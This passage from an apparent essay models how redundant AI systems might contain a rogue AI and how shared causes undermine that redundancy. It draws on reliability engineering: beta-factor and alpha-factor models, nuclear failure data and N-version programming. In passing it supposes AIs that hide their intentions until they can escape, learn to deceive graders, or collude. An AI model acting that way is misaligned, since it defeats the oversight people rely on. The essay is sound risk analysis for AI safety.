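The third case uses a collaboration cost, c, to model the range between these two. When M AIs work together, their combined capability is the sum of their individual capabilities divided by $M^c$, and they choose whichever team is strongest. At c = 0 this is the perfect sum, and at c = 1 or more a team is never stronger than its best member. The final version multiplies the result by an asymmetry factor, a, which is below 1 if escaping is easier than capturing.

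A small example shows how quickly the two factors weaken the defence. Suppose nine AIs, each with a capability of 1, face a rogue.

| Collaboration cost (c) | Strongest rogue they can hold if a = 1 | Strongest rogue they can hold if a = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 |

In the bottom right-hand corner, any of the AIs could escape from the others, so the structure is series. Inefficient collaboration also makes a few strong defenders far more effective than many weak ones. With c = 0.5 and a = 1, containing a rogue AI of capability 10 takes more than 100 AIs of capability 1, but two of capability 8 are enough.

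The essay draws these inputs from probability distributions and looks at the resulting range of risks. The chance of turning rogue averages 5 percent but may be considerably higher, c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a has a median of 0.37, with about a one in six chance of being above 1. The essay favours the rogue because a rogue system can hide its intentions until the best moment to escape.

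The essay assumes that improvements arrive at random and that each multiplies an AI's capability by a constant factor. The logarithm of capability is then roughly normally distributed, with equal mean and variance that grow over time. When the mean and variance are 1, the strongest of 200 AIs is typically about 16 times as capable as the median one. When they reach 10, it is about 6,000 times as capable.

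With the narrow, early spread, the risk was at most 15 percent for ten AIs and at most 1 percent for 200, each with 95 percent confidence. With the wide spread, a risk of more than 10 percent was quite likely even with 200 AIs. The essay concludes that redundancy is useful while superhuman AI is in its early stages but will probably work less well over time, perhaps quite quickly.

Under the essay's own assumptions, a single AI with nothing to stop it has a risk of at most 15 percent, the same upper limit as for ten AIs and with the same confidence. Ten AIs might still have a lower average risk. In some of the draws, collaboration is so difficult, or escape so easy, that several of the ten could get away from the rest, and each then adds to the risk as in a series structure.

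The essay acknowledges that its input distributions are guesses and invites readers to substitute their own. It says q is more likely to rise with capability, but keeps q constant for simplicity, which probably makes redundancy look better than it is. The model also gives no period over which an AI might turn rogue, so its 5 percent can't be compared with an annual figure.

The formula omits two further complications that the essay names. Rogue AIs might conceal their plans and help one another, but the formula counts every AI except the escaping one as part of the defence, including any others that have turned rogue. Capabilities might also not be independent. If all the AIs improved together, the strongest would have a smaller lead and the others could contain it more easily. But AIs that improve together may also go wrong together, and among current models, the more accurate ones share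 more of their errors.

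## Common-cause failure: when one cause strikes many systems

Several AI systems can fail together without influencing one another, because one cause can reach them all through something they share. Nuclear engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s, because a plant's safety depends on backup pumps and generators that don't fail along with the main ones. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, reports that in risk assessments of nuclear plants, shared causes are the main reason redundant systems are unavailable.

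In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen note that engineers have never agreed on an exact definition of common-cause failure. A 2004 definition from the nuclear industry covers any event in which a shared cause directly disables two or more components at about the same time. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, counts the event only if the whole system fails as a result. The difference would matter for AI. If a bad update made three of a hundred AI systems harmful, but a catastrophe required twenty, only the nuclear definition would count the event. Near misses like that would probably be most of the evidence.

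### Root causes and coupling factors

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into two elements. The *root cause* is the most basic reason for a failure, the one that engineers would have to correct to prevent similar failures. The *coupling factor* is the shared property that exposes several components to the root cause. In the bad fuel example, the contamination is the root cause and the common fuel supply is the coupling factor.

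Each element has its own remedy. Cleaner fuel makes each engine less likely to stop, whether alone or with the other. Separate fuel supplies may leave each engine as likely to stop as before, but they make a double failure much less likely.

In a cascading failure, one system's failure causes another's, as when an engine explodes and a fragment destroys the engine beside it. A common cause instead acts directly on each system. For example, an update that makes ten AI systems harmful is a common cause, but one harmful system that corrupts nine others starts a cascade.

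Some shared causes, like a power surge, act at once, while others, like heat or vibration, wear components down over months. A slow cause may give engineers time to notice the first failure and protect the rest. Wyman and Johnson report in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that hardware failures with a shared cause in reactor protection systems are often spread out in time, which has helped plants cope with them. However, identical software in identical backup systems can fail in all of them simultaneously, and so can copies of one AI model.

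### The beta-factor model

Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, introduced what is perhaps still the most common way to put shared causes into the formulas. It adds one parameter, the *beta factor* β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause striking all components at once. A component with failure probability q can then fail in two ways. A shared cause strikes with probability βq and disables every component. The component can also fail by itself with probability (1 − β)q, independently of the others. (Both can happen in the same period, so the true total is very slightly below q.)

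If the shared cause strikes, all n components fail, which is enough for any threshold k. If it doesn't, the ordinary binomial sum applies, with (1 − β)q in place of q. Writing $R'(n, k)$ for that sum gives

$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ of } n \text{ fail}) = \beta q + (1 - \beta q)\,R'(n, k).$$

For a parallel structure, $R'$ is $[(1-\beta)q]^n$. With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared cause occurs with probability 0.001, and each component fails on its own with probability 0.009. Two parallel components both fail with probability 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009², or about 0.0011. If all their failures were independent, that probability would be 0.0001.

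| Parallel components (n) | Risk if independent | Risk if β = 0.1 | Reduction in risk compared with one component, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | none |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 | 9.3-fold |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010007 | 9.99-fold |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.001 | 10-fold |

The second component provides nearly all the benefit. Adding more components cannot reduce the risk below βq, which is 0.001 here. A single component fails with probability q, so redundancy can reduce the risk by a factor of at most 1/β.

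This cap removes most of the safety that independence seemed to provide. If β were 0.1, Dung and Mai's ten safety techniques would all fail together about once in 100 cases instead of once in ten billion. A single technique that failed a tenth as often as each of these would be just as safe. With the same β, the largest q that keeps the total risk of 100 parallel AI systems to 1 percent drops from 95.5 percent to 10 percent, and it would still be 10 percent with a million systems.

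A fault tree can also include a shared cause as a separate basic event. In the earlier tree, an update that could turn all three AI systems harmful would be a minimal cut set by itself. If such updates accounted for a tenth of each system's 10 percent failure probability, the total risk would rise from 1.45 to 2.3 percent. Rausand and Lundteigen suggest modelling specific causes, such as a power failure or a flood, this way when there are data on them, and using something like a beta factor for the rest.

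They also point out that the common-cause part of the risk is the same whatever the threshold. Raising k protects only against independent failures, because the model assumes that a shared cause spares nothing. (In a series structure, a higher β slightly lowers the risk, because several failures at once do no more harm than one.)

### Causes that strike only some components

Shared causes often disable only some components. Govardhan Rao and colleagues found 20 versions of the beta-factor model. They report that the original suits pairs of components but understates the reliability of systems with more backups. When the threshold is between 1 and n, the analyst needs to know how many components one event is likely to disable.

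Vesely's *binomial failure rate model* of 1977 treats the shared cause as a shock that each component may survive. In *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model*, each component has a constant failure rate of its own, and shocks also arrive at a constant rate. A shock disables each component with probability p, independently of the others. If the chance of a shock during the period is s, the chance that a shock causes at least k failures is

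$$s \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

Rausand and Lundteigen give an example with three components and p = 0.2. A shock disables all three with probability 0.008 and at least two with probability 0.104, so it is 13 times as likely to make the system fail when k is 2 as when k is 3. In the beta-factor model, changing k from 3 to 2 would not affect the common-cause risk.

In a large population, the risk of catastrophe from a shock depends mostly on whether p is above or below the share of systems needed for catastrophe, as it does with q when systems are independent. Suppose a catastrophe takes 20 harmful AI systems out of 100. A shock that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and turns each system harmful with probability 0.3 adds 0.3 percentage points to every system's q. A shock with a 3 percent chance and a p of 0.1 adds the same amount. But the first shock causes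 a catastrophe 99.1 percent of the time when it strikes, and the second 0.20 percent of the time, so the yearly risks are 0.99 and 0.006 percent. An analyst could not distinguish the two cases from data on how often individual systems fail.

The binomial failure rate model also sets no lower limit above zero on the probability that a shock disables a whole parallel structure. That probability is $p^n$ for n components, which keeps falling as n grows unless p is 1. Adding backups therefore helps against every shock except one that is certain to disable them all. The model is hard to use because estimating how often shocks occur requires a record of every shock, including those that did no damage.

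The *multiple beta-factor model*, which Per Hokstad developed as part of a Norwegian method called PDS, uses conditional probabilities instead. Here β is the chance that a second component has failed if the first has, and β₂ is the chance that a third has failed if two have. Three components all fail with probability β₂βq. At least two fail with probability (3 − 2β₂)βq, where the 3 is there because any of three pairs could fail. The 2013 version of PDS sets β₂ at 0.5, which makes these probabilities 0.5βq and 2βq.

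PDS includes similar multipliers for larger groups. For six components with q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, they give the following risks.

| Failures needed (k) | Risk if all six are independent | Common-cause risk, original beta-factor model | Common-cause risk, PDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.45% |
| 3 | 0.0020% | 0.1% | 0.19% |
| 4 | 0.000015% | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.00000006% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
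| 6 | 0.0000000001% | 0.1% | 0.015% |

Under PDS, raising k from 2 to 6 makes a common-cause disaster 30 times less likely. That is a useful gain, but if failures were independent, the same change would make disaster more than a billion times less likely. The PDS multipliers come from expert judgement.

Mosleh and Siu proposed a model based on recorded failures in 1987, according to O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*. Their *alpha-factor model* starts from a list of failure events, each of which disabled at least one component in a group. If $N_j$ events disabled exactly j of the n components, then

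$$\alpha_j = \frac{N_j}{N_1 + N_2 + \cdots + N_n}.$$

Adding the alpha factors from k to n gives the share of failure events large enough to cause a catastrophe by themselves. The model doesn't require a record of harmless shocks or a binomial distribution for the number of failures per event. But it assumes that the components in a group are interchangeable and that ratios from past events will hold elsewhere.

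### Values from industry

Engineers who lack failure data often estimate β from a checklist. The IEC 61508 checklist has 37 questions: 20 on physical design, 3 on analysis, 10 on human operators and 4 on the environment. The score gives a β of 0.5 to 5 percent for logic solvers, which process the signals, and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and final elements such as valves. Redundancy can therefore reduce the risk by a factor of at most 20 to 200 for logic solvers and 10 to 100 for sensors and final elements.

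Rausand and Lundteigen criticize this checklist on several grounds. Even designers find some questions hard to answer, the standard doesn't explain the scores, and making one or two improvements may leave β unchanged. The checklist also gives a lot of credit for diverse equipment, which some industries avoid because it can lead to maintenance mistakes. An older checklist, from Humphreys in 1987, gives β a wider range, from 0.1 percent for the best answers to 30 percent for the worst. It weights operating procedures more heavily than any other factor.

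Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures in the nuclear industry for the US regulator. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate an α₂ of 0.0107 for two motor-driven pumps failing to start, so about one failure event in 93 disables both pumps. β is the shared fraction of component failures rather than of events, so α₂ has to be converted. Out of 10,000 events, 107 would disable both pumps and 9,893 only one, for a total of 10,107 pump failures. Of these, 214 are shared, so β is 2.1 percent and redundancy can reduce the risk at most 47-fold.

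The value of α₂ for these pumps also depends on the cause. It is 0.0152 for design faults, 0.0194 for human errors and 0.0347 for environmental causes, such as debris or extreme temperatures. Before looking at the data for a particular component, analysts start from a typical value, called a prior, which also varies by type of component. The priors for strainers, which filter debris out of water, are two to three times higher than the general priors, while those for pumps are 40 to 70 percent lower.

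US plants recorded 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 (32.8 a year), but only 13 from 2017 to 2020 (3.3 a year). The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that the lack of failures makes the alpha factors harder to estimate. Some published values already rest on almost no data. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) found only five plants with more than one turbine-driven pump in their auxiliary feedwater systems, which supply backup cooling water. Those pumps had no common-cause failures and at most one independent failure in 15 years, so the estimates equal the priors or are close to them.

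### Coupling factors among AI systems

Rausand and Lundteigen's list of coupling factors includes having the same design, hardware, software, staff, procedures, environment or location. Most of these have a fairly close counterpart in AI.

| Engineering | AI | How one cause could affect many systems |
|---|---|---|
| Same design | Same base model | Every product built on the model inherits a harmful goal |
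| Same design principles | Same training method | Several developers reward their models for behaviour that looks good to a grader, and the models learn to deceive |
| Same environment | Same training data | An attacker plants text on the web that many developers then use for training |
| Same procedures | Same evaluations | Models with the same fault all pass a test that can't detect it |
| Same software | Same software | An attacker takes over many AI agents through a flaw in the program that runs them |
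| Same hardware and location | Same cloud provider | An intruder tampers with the models of every developer that uses the provider |
| Same maintenance staff | Same update | A faulty update changes every running copy within hours |

Evaluations differ from the other common causes because they can miss a fault but don't create it. Suppose two developers' models have the same fault, and any given test has a 10 percent chance of missing it. If the developers use independent tests, there is a 1 percent chance that both models pass. If they use the same test, and it gives the same result for both models, the chance is 10 percent.

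For digital equipment in nuclear plants, Ma and colleagues distinguish between redundant copies of software that fail together and a single digital failure that affects several machines. They recommend putting the second kind directly into the system model instead of covering it with an alpha factor. A cloud provider that many AI systems depend on resembles the second kind and could go into a fault tree in the same way. An outage at the provider is dangerous only if it stops guards, whereas an intruder there might make the AI systems harmful.

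Updates can quickly spread both faults and repairs. To limit the spread of faults while keeping much of the benefit of quick repairs, a developer can update a few copies first and wait before updating the rest. If a fault shows up during the wait, it affects only those few copies. This doesn't help against a fault that stays hidden until every copy has it.

Before estimating anything, engineers group components that the same cause could affect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says the members of such a group are usually similar in, for example, mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. AI systems would belong to several overlapping groups, since two products might have different base models but the same cloud provider.

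The number of AI systems that share a cause of failure matters most when it is close to the number that would cause a catastrophe. Suppose seven of ten systems use the same base model, and a fault in it has a 0.1 percent chance of turning all seven harmful in a given year. The other three each have an independent 1 percent chance of turning harmful. If catastrophe takes eight harmful systems, at least one of those three must also turn harmful, so the yearly risk of catastrophe from the fault is 0.003 percent. If the threshold stayed at eight, adding an eleventh system would raise this risk to 0.004 percent if its design were unrelated, but to 0.1 percent if it used the shared base model, because the fault alone would then turn eight systems harmful.

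### Choosing a beta factor for AI

No record comparable to the nuclear database exists for AI systems. Estimating alpha factors would require more than a list of incidents, because each entry would also need to include how many similar systems were at risk and how many failed. Researchers have measured how often current models make the same mistakes, but a wrong answer on a test is a much milder failure than turning harmful.

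Industrial values of β are a poor substitute for values estimated from AI systems. Govardhan Rao and colleagues describe the IEC 61508 method as covering hardware-related failures, but many of the shared faults in AI would be in training or software. Values are hard to transfer even between similar machines. Some nuclear risk models apply factors estimated within one reactor unit to equipment in different units, and Ma and colleagues report concern that this overstates the risk, because the links between units are probably weaker. Similarly, a β estimated from copies of one developer's model would probably be too high for models from different developers.

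A beta factor for AI is therefore a judgement, and in a large parallel population the risk that every system fails is roughly proportional to that factor. With q = 0.01 per year, the annual risk is about 1 in 20,000 if β is 0.5 percent, 1 in 1,000 if it is 10 percent, and 1 in 200 if it is 50 percent. All 20 of the industrial models also need expert judgement, but a nuclear engineer can compare an estimate with past failures.

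β may be easier to judge for one cause at a time. For copies of a single model, β should be close to 1 for a harmful goal acquired in training, and much lower for manipulation by a user in one conversation. The overall β is the average of these values, weighted by each cause's share of q. If training accounts for a tenth of q, with a β of 1, and manipulation accounts for the rest, with a β of 0.01, the overall β is 0.109. More than nine-tenths of that comes from training, although manipulation causes nine times as many failures in any one copy.

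## How correlation changes the risk under each structure

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause of failure greatly raises the risk under a parallel structure and slightly lowers it under a series structure. Most other kinds of correlation have the same effects. If each system keeps the same failure probability q but the systems become more likely to fail together, they also become more likely to stay sound together. This raises the risk in a parallel structure, where one sound system is enough to prevent a catastrophe, and lowers it in a series structure, where one harmful system is enough to cause one.

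When components share a power supply, the parallel formula is too optimistic, but the series formula is too pessimistic. Textbooks sometimes mention only the first error. TU Berlin's *System Reliability*, for example, warns before giving both formulas that they are too optimistic in this case.

### Two components

Suppose two components fail with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let c be their covariance, the amount by which the chance that both fail exceeds $q_1q_2$. Then

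$$P(\text{both fail}) = q_1q_2 + c,$$

$$P(\text{at least one fails}) = q_1 + q_2 - q_1q_2 - c.$$

The second line subtracts the chance of a double failure because $q_1 + q_2$ counts it twice. A positive $c$ therefore raises the parallel risk and lowers the series risk by the same amount.

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, describes a network defence process in which one AI step classifies a piece of traffic and a second identifies the type of attack. The process fails if either step does. Li takes a failure probability of 5 percent for each step and a correlation of 0.298, which makes c about 0.014. Correlation lowers the chance that at least one step fails from 9.75 to 8.3 percent. If the same two steps were backups for each other, it would raise the chance that both fail from 0.25 to 1.67 percent. Both changes are 1.4 percentage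 points, but in relative terms correlation usually harms a parallel structure far more than it helps a series one. Here it would multiply the parallel structure's failure probability by 6.7, while it reduces the series structure's by about 15 percent.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect, as TU Delft's *System Reliability* points out, and a parallel system whose components can never fail together is certain to survive. Something like this could happen with AI if the first system to turn harmful always led people to shut down the rest in time. For a series structure, the worst case is that no two failures ever happen in the same year. With ten systems and q = 0.059, the series risk would then be 59 percent, compared with 46 percent if failures were independent and 5.9 percent if the systems always failed together.

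### Three or more components

With more than two components, knowing that every pair is positively correlated is not enough to tell whether correlation raises or lowers the risk. Li shows this with three components that each fail half the time. In both correlated patterns below, each pair fails together with probability 0.27, slightly more than the 0.25 under independence.

| Number that fail | Independent | Pattern A | Pattern B |
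|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

The series risk is 0.875 under independence, 0.73 in pattern A and 0.96 in pattern B. The parallel risks, in the same order, are 0.125, 0.04 and 0.27. Compared with independence, pattern A lowers the risk under both structures and pattern B raises it. The two patterns have the same q values and pairwise correlations, so knowing those values exactly wouldn't let an analyst tell the patterns apart.

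The result needs a stronger condition called *association*, which Esary, Proschan and Walkup defined in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (1966). Components are associated if the covariance is zero or more between any two quantities that depend on which components have failed and never decrease when one more component fails. Independent components are always associated, and two components are associated if their failures have a non-negative covariance.

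The proof for n components removes them one at a time. Let the first quantity be 1 if component 1 fails, and let the second be 1 if all the others fail. Since their covariance is not negative, the chance that all n fail is at least $q_1$ times the chance that the other n − 1 do. Repeating the step gives

$$P(\text{all fail}) \ge q_1q_2\cdots q_n.$$

Association also holds when one counts working components instead of failed ones, so the same argument gives

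$$P(\text{at least one fails}) \le 1 - (1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_n).$$

Li applies this pair of inequalities to chains of AI decisions under the name "Dependence Duality".

For structures between series and parallel, Huseby and Dahl conclude that a wrong assumption of independence could err in either direction. They do give limits that hold for any associated components. For a k-out-of-n structure with equal failure probabilities, these become

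$$q^k \le P(\text{at least } k \text{ of } n \text{ fail}) \le 1-(1-q)^{n-k+1}.$$

With ten systems, q = 0.059 and k = 3, the risk could be anywhere from 0.02 to 39 percent. To narrow that range, the analyst has to specify the form of the dependence.

### Ten systems that share one q

Suppose one training method produced ten AI systems. There is a 90 percent chance that the method works well, in which case each system has q = 0.01 for the year, and a 10 percent chance that it works badly, in which case each has q = 0.5. Given how well the method works, the systems fail independently. The average q is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, so the natural comparison is with ten independent systems that each have q = 0.059.

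| Failures needed (k) | Risk with a shared q | Risk if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (series) | 19% | 46% |
| 2 | 10.3% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 6.2% | 0.014% |
| 10 (parallel) | about 1 in 10,000 | about 5 in 10 trillion |

The effect of correlation changes sign between k = 2 and k = 3. Correlation more than halves the series risk, makes almost no difference at k = 2, and multiplies the risk by five at k = 3 and by about 200 million at k = 10.

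Correlation can't lower the risk at every threshold. A year with three failures counts towards the risk at k = 1, 2 and 3, so the risks for all ten thresholds add up to the average number of failures, which is 0.59 in both columns. Any reduction at low thresholds is therefore matched by an equal increase at higher ones. The shared q makes years with no failures (81 percent instead of 54) and years with four or more (8.3 percent instead of 0.19) more likely, and years with one to three less likely.

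A shared q always produces a single crossing of this kind. To see why, we can divide the chance of exactly i failures under a shared q by the chance under independence. This ratio is a sum of exponential curves in i, so it can fall and then rise but can't fall again. It therefore starts above 1, dips below it and ends above it. *Crossing Properties of Mixture Distributions* (1989) uses more general tools to compare such mixtures across a wide family of distributions.

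The position of the crossing depends on how common failures are. When they are rare, correlation lowers the risk only if a single failure is enough for catastrophe. If both possible values of q were ten times smaller, 0.001 and 0.05, a shared q would still lower the series risk, from 5.7 percent to 4.9 percent, but it would now raise the risk at k = 2, from 0.15 percent to 0.87 percent.

The beta-factor model also uses a shared failure probability q, which becomes 1 whenever the shared cause occurs. *The reliability of exchangeable binary systems* covers the general case, in which components are "positive dependent by mixture". It estimates the reliability of k-out-of-n:F systems from the moments of the mixture, which are the averages of q, q², q³ and so on. For example, the probability that a parallel system fails is the average of $q^n$.

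### Correlation that comes from ignorance

The ten systems' failures are correlated because all ten were trained with the same method, and nobody knows whether it works. This is true even if the systems run in different countries and never exchange a message.

If one system turns harmful, the chance that the method is bad rises from 10 to 85 percent, and the chance that any other given system will turn harmful rises from 5.9 to 43 percent. The systems are therefore not independent for anyone who is unsure whether the method is good, though they would be for someone who knew. At k = 3, that person would put the risk at 0.011 percent if the method is good and 94.5 percent if it is bad. The average of these two risks, weighted by the probability of each case, is the 9.5 percent in the table. The 1.8 percent in the other column matches neither of these risks nor their average.

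This ignorance makes the systems' failures correlated only if it is about something the systems have in common. If each of the ten systems had its own separate 10 percent chance of being bad, they would be independent, each with the average q. The critics of building many different AGIs at once made the most extreme version of this point, in which the shared q is either 0 or 1.

When q is uncertain, putting a best estimate of it into the formulas gives the wrong risk, even if the estimate is correct on average. The parallel formula, $q^n$, curves upwards as q increases, so high values of q add more risk than low values take away, and the best estimate gives a risk that is too low. The series formula, $1-(1-q)^n$, curves the other way, so the best estimate gives a risk that is too high. An analyst who is uncertain about q should calculate the risk for each plausible value and then take the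 average.

The same applies to conjunctive models of AI risk. In the earlier illustration of Bates's argument, the probabilities of the six steps varied independently, and the average risk was 1.6 percent. If a single unknown fact were equally likely to put all six at 10 percent or all six at 90 percent, the average risk would be 27 percent.

Observation can remove ignorance but not a physical shared cause. If all ten systems ran for a year without a failure, the chance that the method is bad would drop from 10 percent to about 1 in 8,000, because ten bad systems would almost never all get through a year. This evidence is much weaker if a bad method produces systems that behave well until some opportunity arrives. In a series structure, the discovery that the method is bad would also come too late.

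Years combine in series, since a catastrophe in any of them counts, so correlation between years lowers the total risk. Suppose catastrophe takes three failures in one year and people repair every failed system before the next. If the method is permanently good or bad, the shared q stays the same and the risk over ten years is 10.1 percent. This is barely more than in the first year, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the method is bad. If each year instead brought a fresh 10 percent chance of bad conditions, the ten-year risk would be 63 percent.

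### Large populations with a shared q

When the systems were independent and the threshold was a fixed share f of the population, the risk fell toward zero as the population grew, as long as q was below f. A shared q removes that protection. Here is the same example with a threshold of 20 percent.

| AI systems (n) | Failures needed (k) | Risk with a shared q | Risk if independent, q = 0.059 |
|---|---|---|---|
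| 10 | 2 | 10.3% | 11.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 10.0% | about 1 in 700,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 10.0% | about 1 in 10⁵¹ |

In a large population, the share of systems that fail is very close to the shared q, so the risk approaches the probability that q exceeds f. That probability is 10 percent for any f between 0.01 and 0.5, and zero for any f above 0.5. If f is exactly 0.5, the risk approaches 5 percent, because half the outcomes at q = 0.5 fall on each side of f. Adding systems beyond the first hundred makes almost no difference. The average q matters little except through its link to the chance of a very bad outcome.

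The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that any endless sequence of interchangeable components behaves as if they all shared one unknown failure probability q and failed independently given its value. Components are interchangeable if the probability of a pattern of failures depends only on how many fail, not on which ones. Independence is the special case in which q has only one possible value.

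At a fixed threshold, a shared q only delays the rise in risk. In a series structure with 100 systems, the risk is 67 percent with the shared q and 99.8 percent under independence, and both approach certainty as the number of systems grows. The shared q would keep the series risk from ever exceeding 10 percent only if a good method made failure impossible.

Using several training methods sometimes lowers the risk more than adding systems does. Suppose developers divide a very large population equally among several methods, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being bad, and catastrophe again occurs when 20 percent of the systems fail.

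| Training methods | Bad methods needed for catastrophe | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 19% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 8.1% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% |

The methods are now the components of a k-out-of-n structure. Going from one method to two nearly doubles the risk, because each method is used by half of the systems and one bad method is still enough to cause a catastrophe. Adding a third method lowers the risk, because one bad method then makes only about 17 percent of the systems fail.

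### Inputs that are hard for every program

Software engineers met the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s with *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification and a computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. They hoped the programs would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why the programs probably wouldn't, even if the teams never communicated.

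Their model starts from a population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of that population whose programs would fail on x. It measures how difficult the input is. Two programs picked at random from the population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that arise in use gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

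The first term is the probability of joint failure if the programs fail independently. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Any variation in difficulty makes programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins tossed together under one of two equally common conditions. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under the first condition and 0.6 under the second. Each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent overall. The coins don't influence each other, and the tosses are independent once the condition is known.

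Assuming independence is no safer when failures are rare. In one of their hypothetical examples, about 99 percent of inputs cause no failures, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of the programs to fail. A single program fails about once in 5,000 runs. The formula gives a probability of about 6 in a million that two programs fail together, about 145 times the prediction from independence. Five programs with a majority vote fail about 100 times less often than one program, whereas under independence they would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five under independence.

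Adding programs can also make a majority vote less reliable, because a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on inputs that more than half of the population gets wrong. The earlier figures for majority rule can illustrate this for AI systems. Suppose each system has q = 0.1 in 99 percent of years and q = 0.6 in the other 1 percent, when conditions are bad for all of them. The yearly risk is 10.5 percent with one system, 3.4 percent with three and 1.5 percent with five. It is lowest, at 0.78 percent, with 13 systems, and then rises towards 1 percent, the frequency of bad years. If failures were independent, with the same average q of 0.105, the risk would keep falling towards zero.

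The formula assumes that both programs come from the same population. If they come from two populations that find different inputs hard, the covariance between the two difficulties replaces the variance. Li derives this version for two AI steps that run on different models. The covariance can be negative, as it would be if the second coin in the example had probabilities of 0.6 under the first condition and 0.4 under the second. Both coins would then land tails with probability 0.24, which is a lower risk than if they were independent. Two AI systems would therefore protect each other best if the situations most likely to make one harmful were the least likely to make the other harmful. Separate development doesn't guarantee this, because two teams can work apart and still find the same things difficult.

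### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested independence directly. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The instructors told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and answered questions by email so that nobody would pick up hints in conversation.

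Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already gone through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results for that input was wrong.

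Six of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, and the excess was 100 standard deviations, too large to be explained by chance.

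Their published counts also show how correlation affects risk under different structures. The figures below are failures per million inputs. Those for pairs and trios are averages over all possible combinations of programs.

| Structure | If independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 in series (any failure counts) | 18,800 | 16,500 |
| Majority vote of three | 1.1 | 37 |
| Two in parallel (both must fail) | 0.36 | 13 |
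| Three in parallel (all must fail) | 0.00016 | 1.1 |

In series, the 27 programs did about 13 percent better than they would have if their failures were independent. Pairs in parallel did 36 times worse than expected under independence, and trios did about 7,000 times worse. Redundancy helped less than independence would imply, but it still helped a great deal. A single program failed about 700 times per million on average, while a vote of three failed only 37 times per million.

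The causes fit shared difficulty. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. That mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on each of those 37 occasions.

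The experiment drew strong criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that classroom programmers had written the programs using a casual process, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. They also argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults before the programs were accepted.

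Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments that had reported failure rates, although they acknowledged that one of those experiments might have used especially hard test cases. The students had also tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests. On identical faults, Knight and Leveson pointed out that a vote compares outputs, and that different faults in different parts of two programs can still make both fail on the same input. The Los Angeles study had counted faults without testing whether failures were independent.

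The reply is convincing on that last point, but it can't rule out that a better process would reduce correlation, since nobody had compared two processes on the same problem. More useful evidence came from a later NASA experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, its process closely resembled the one the critics recommended and Kelly took part in it, yet its results also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.6 to 0.02 percent.

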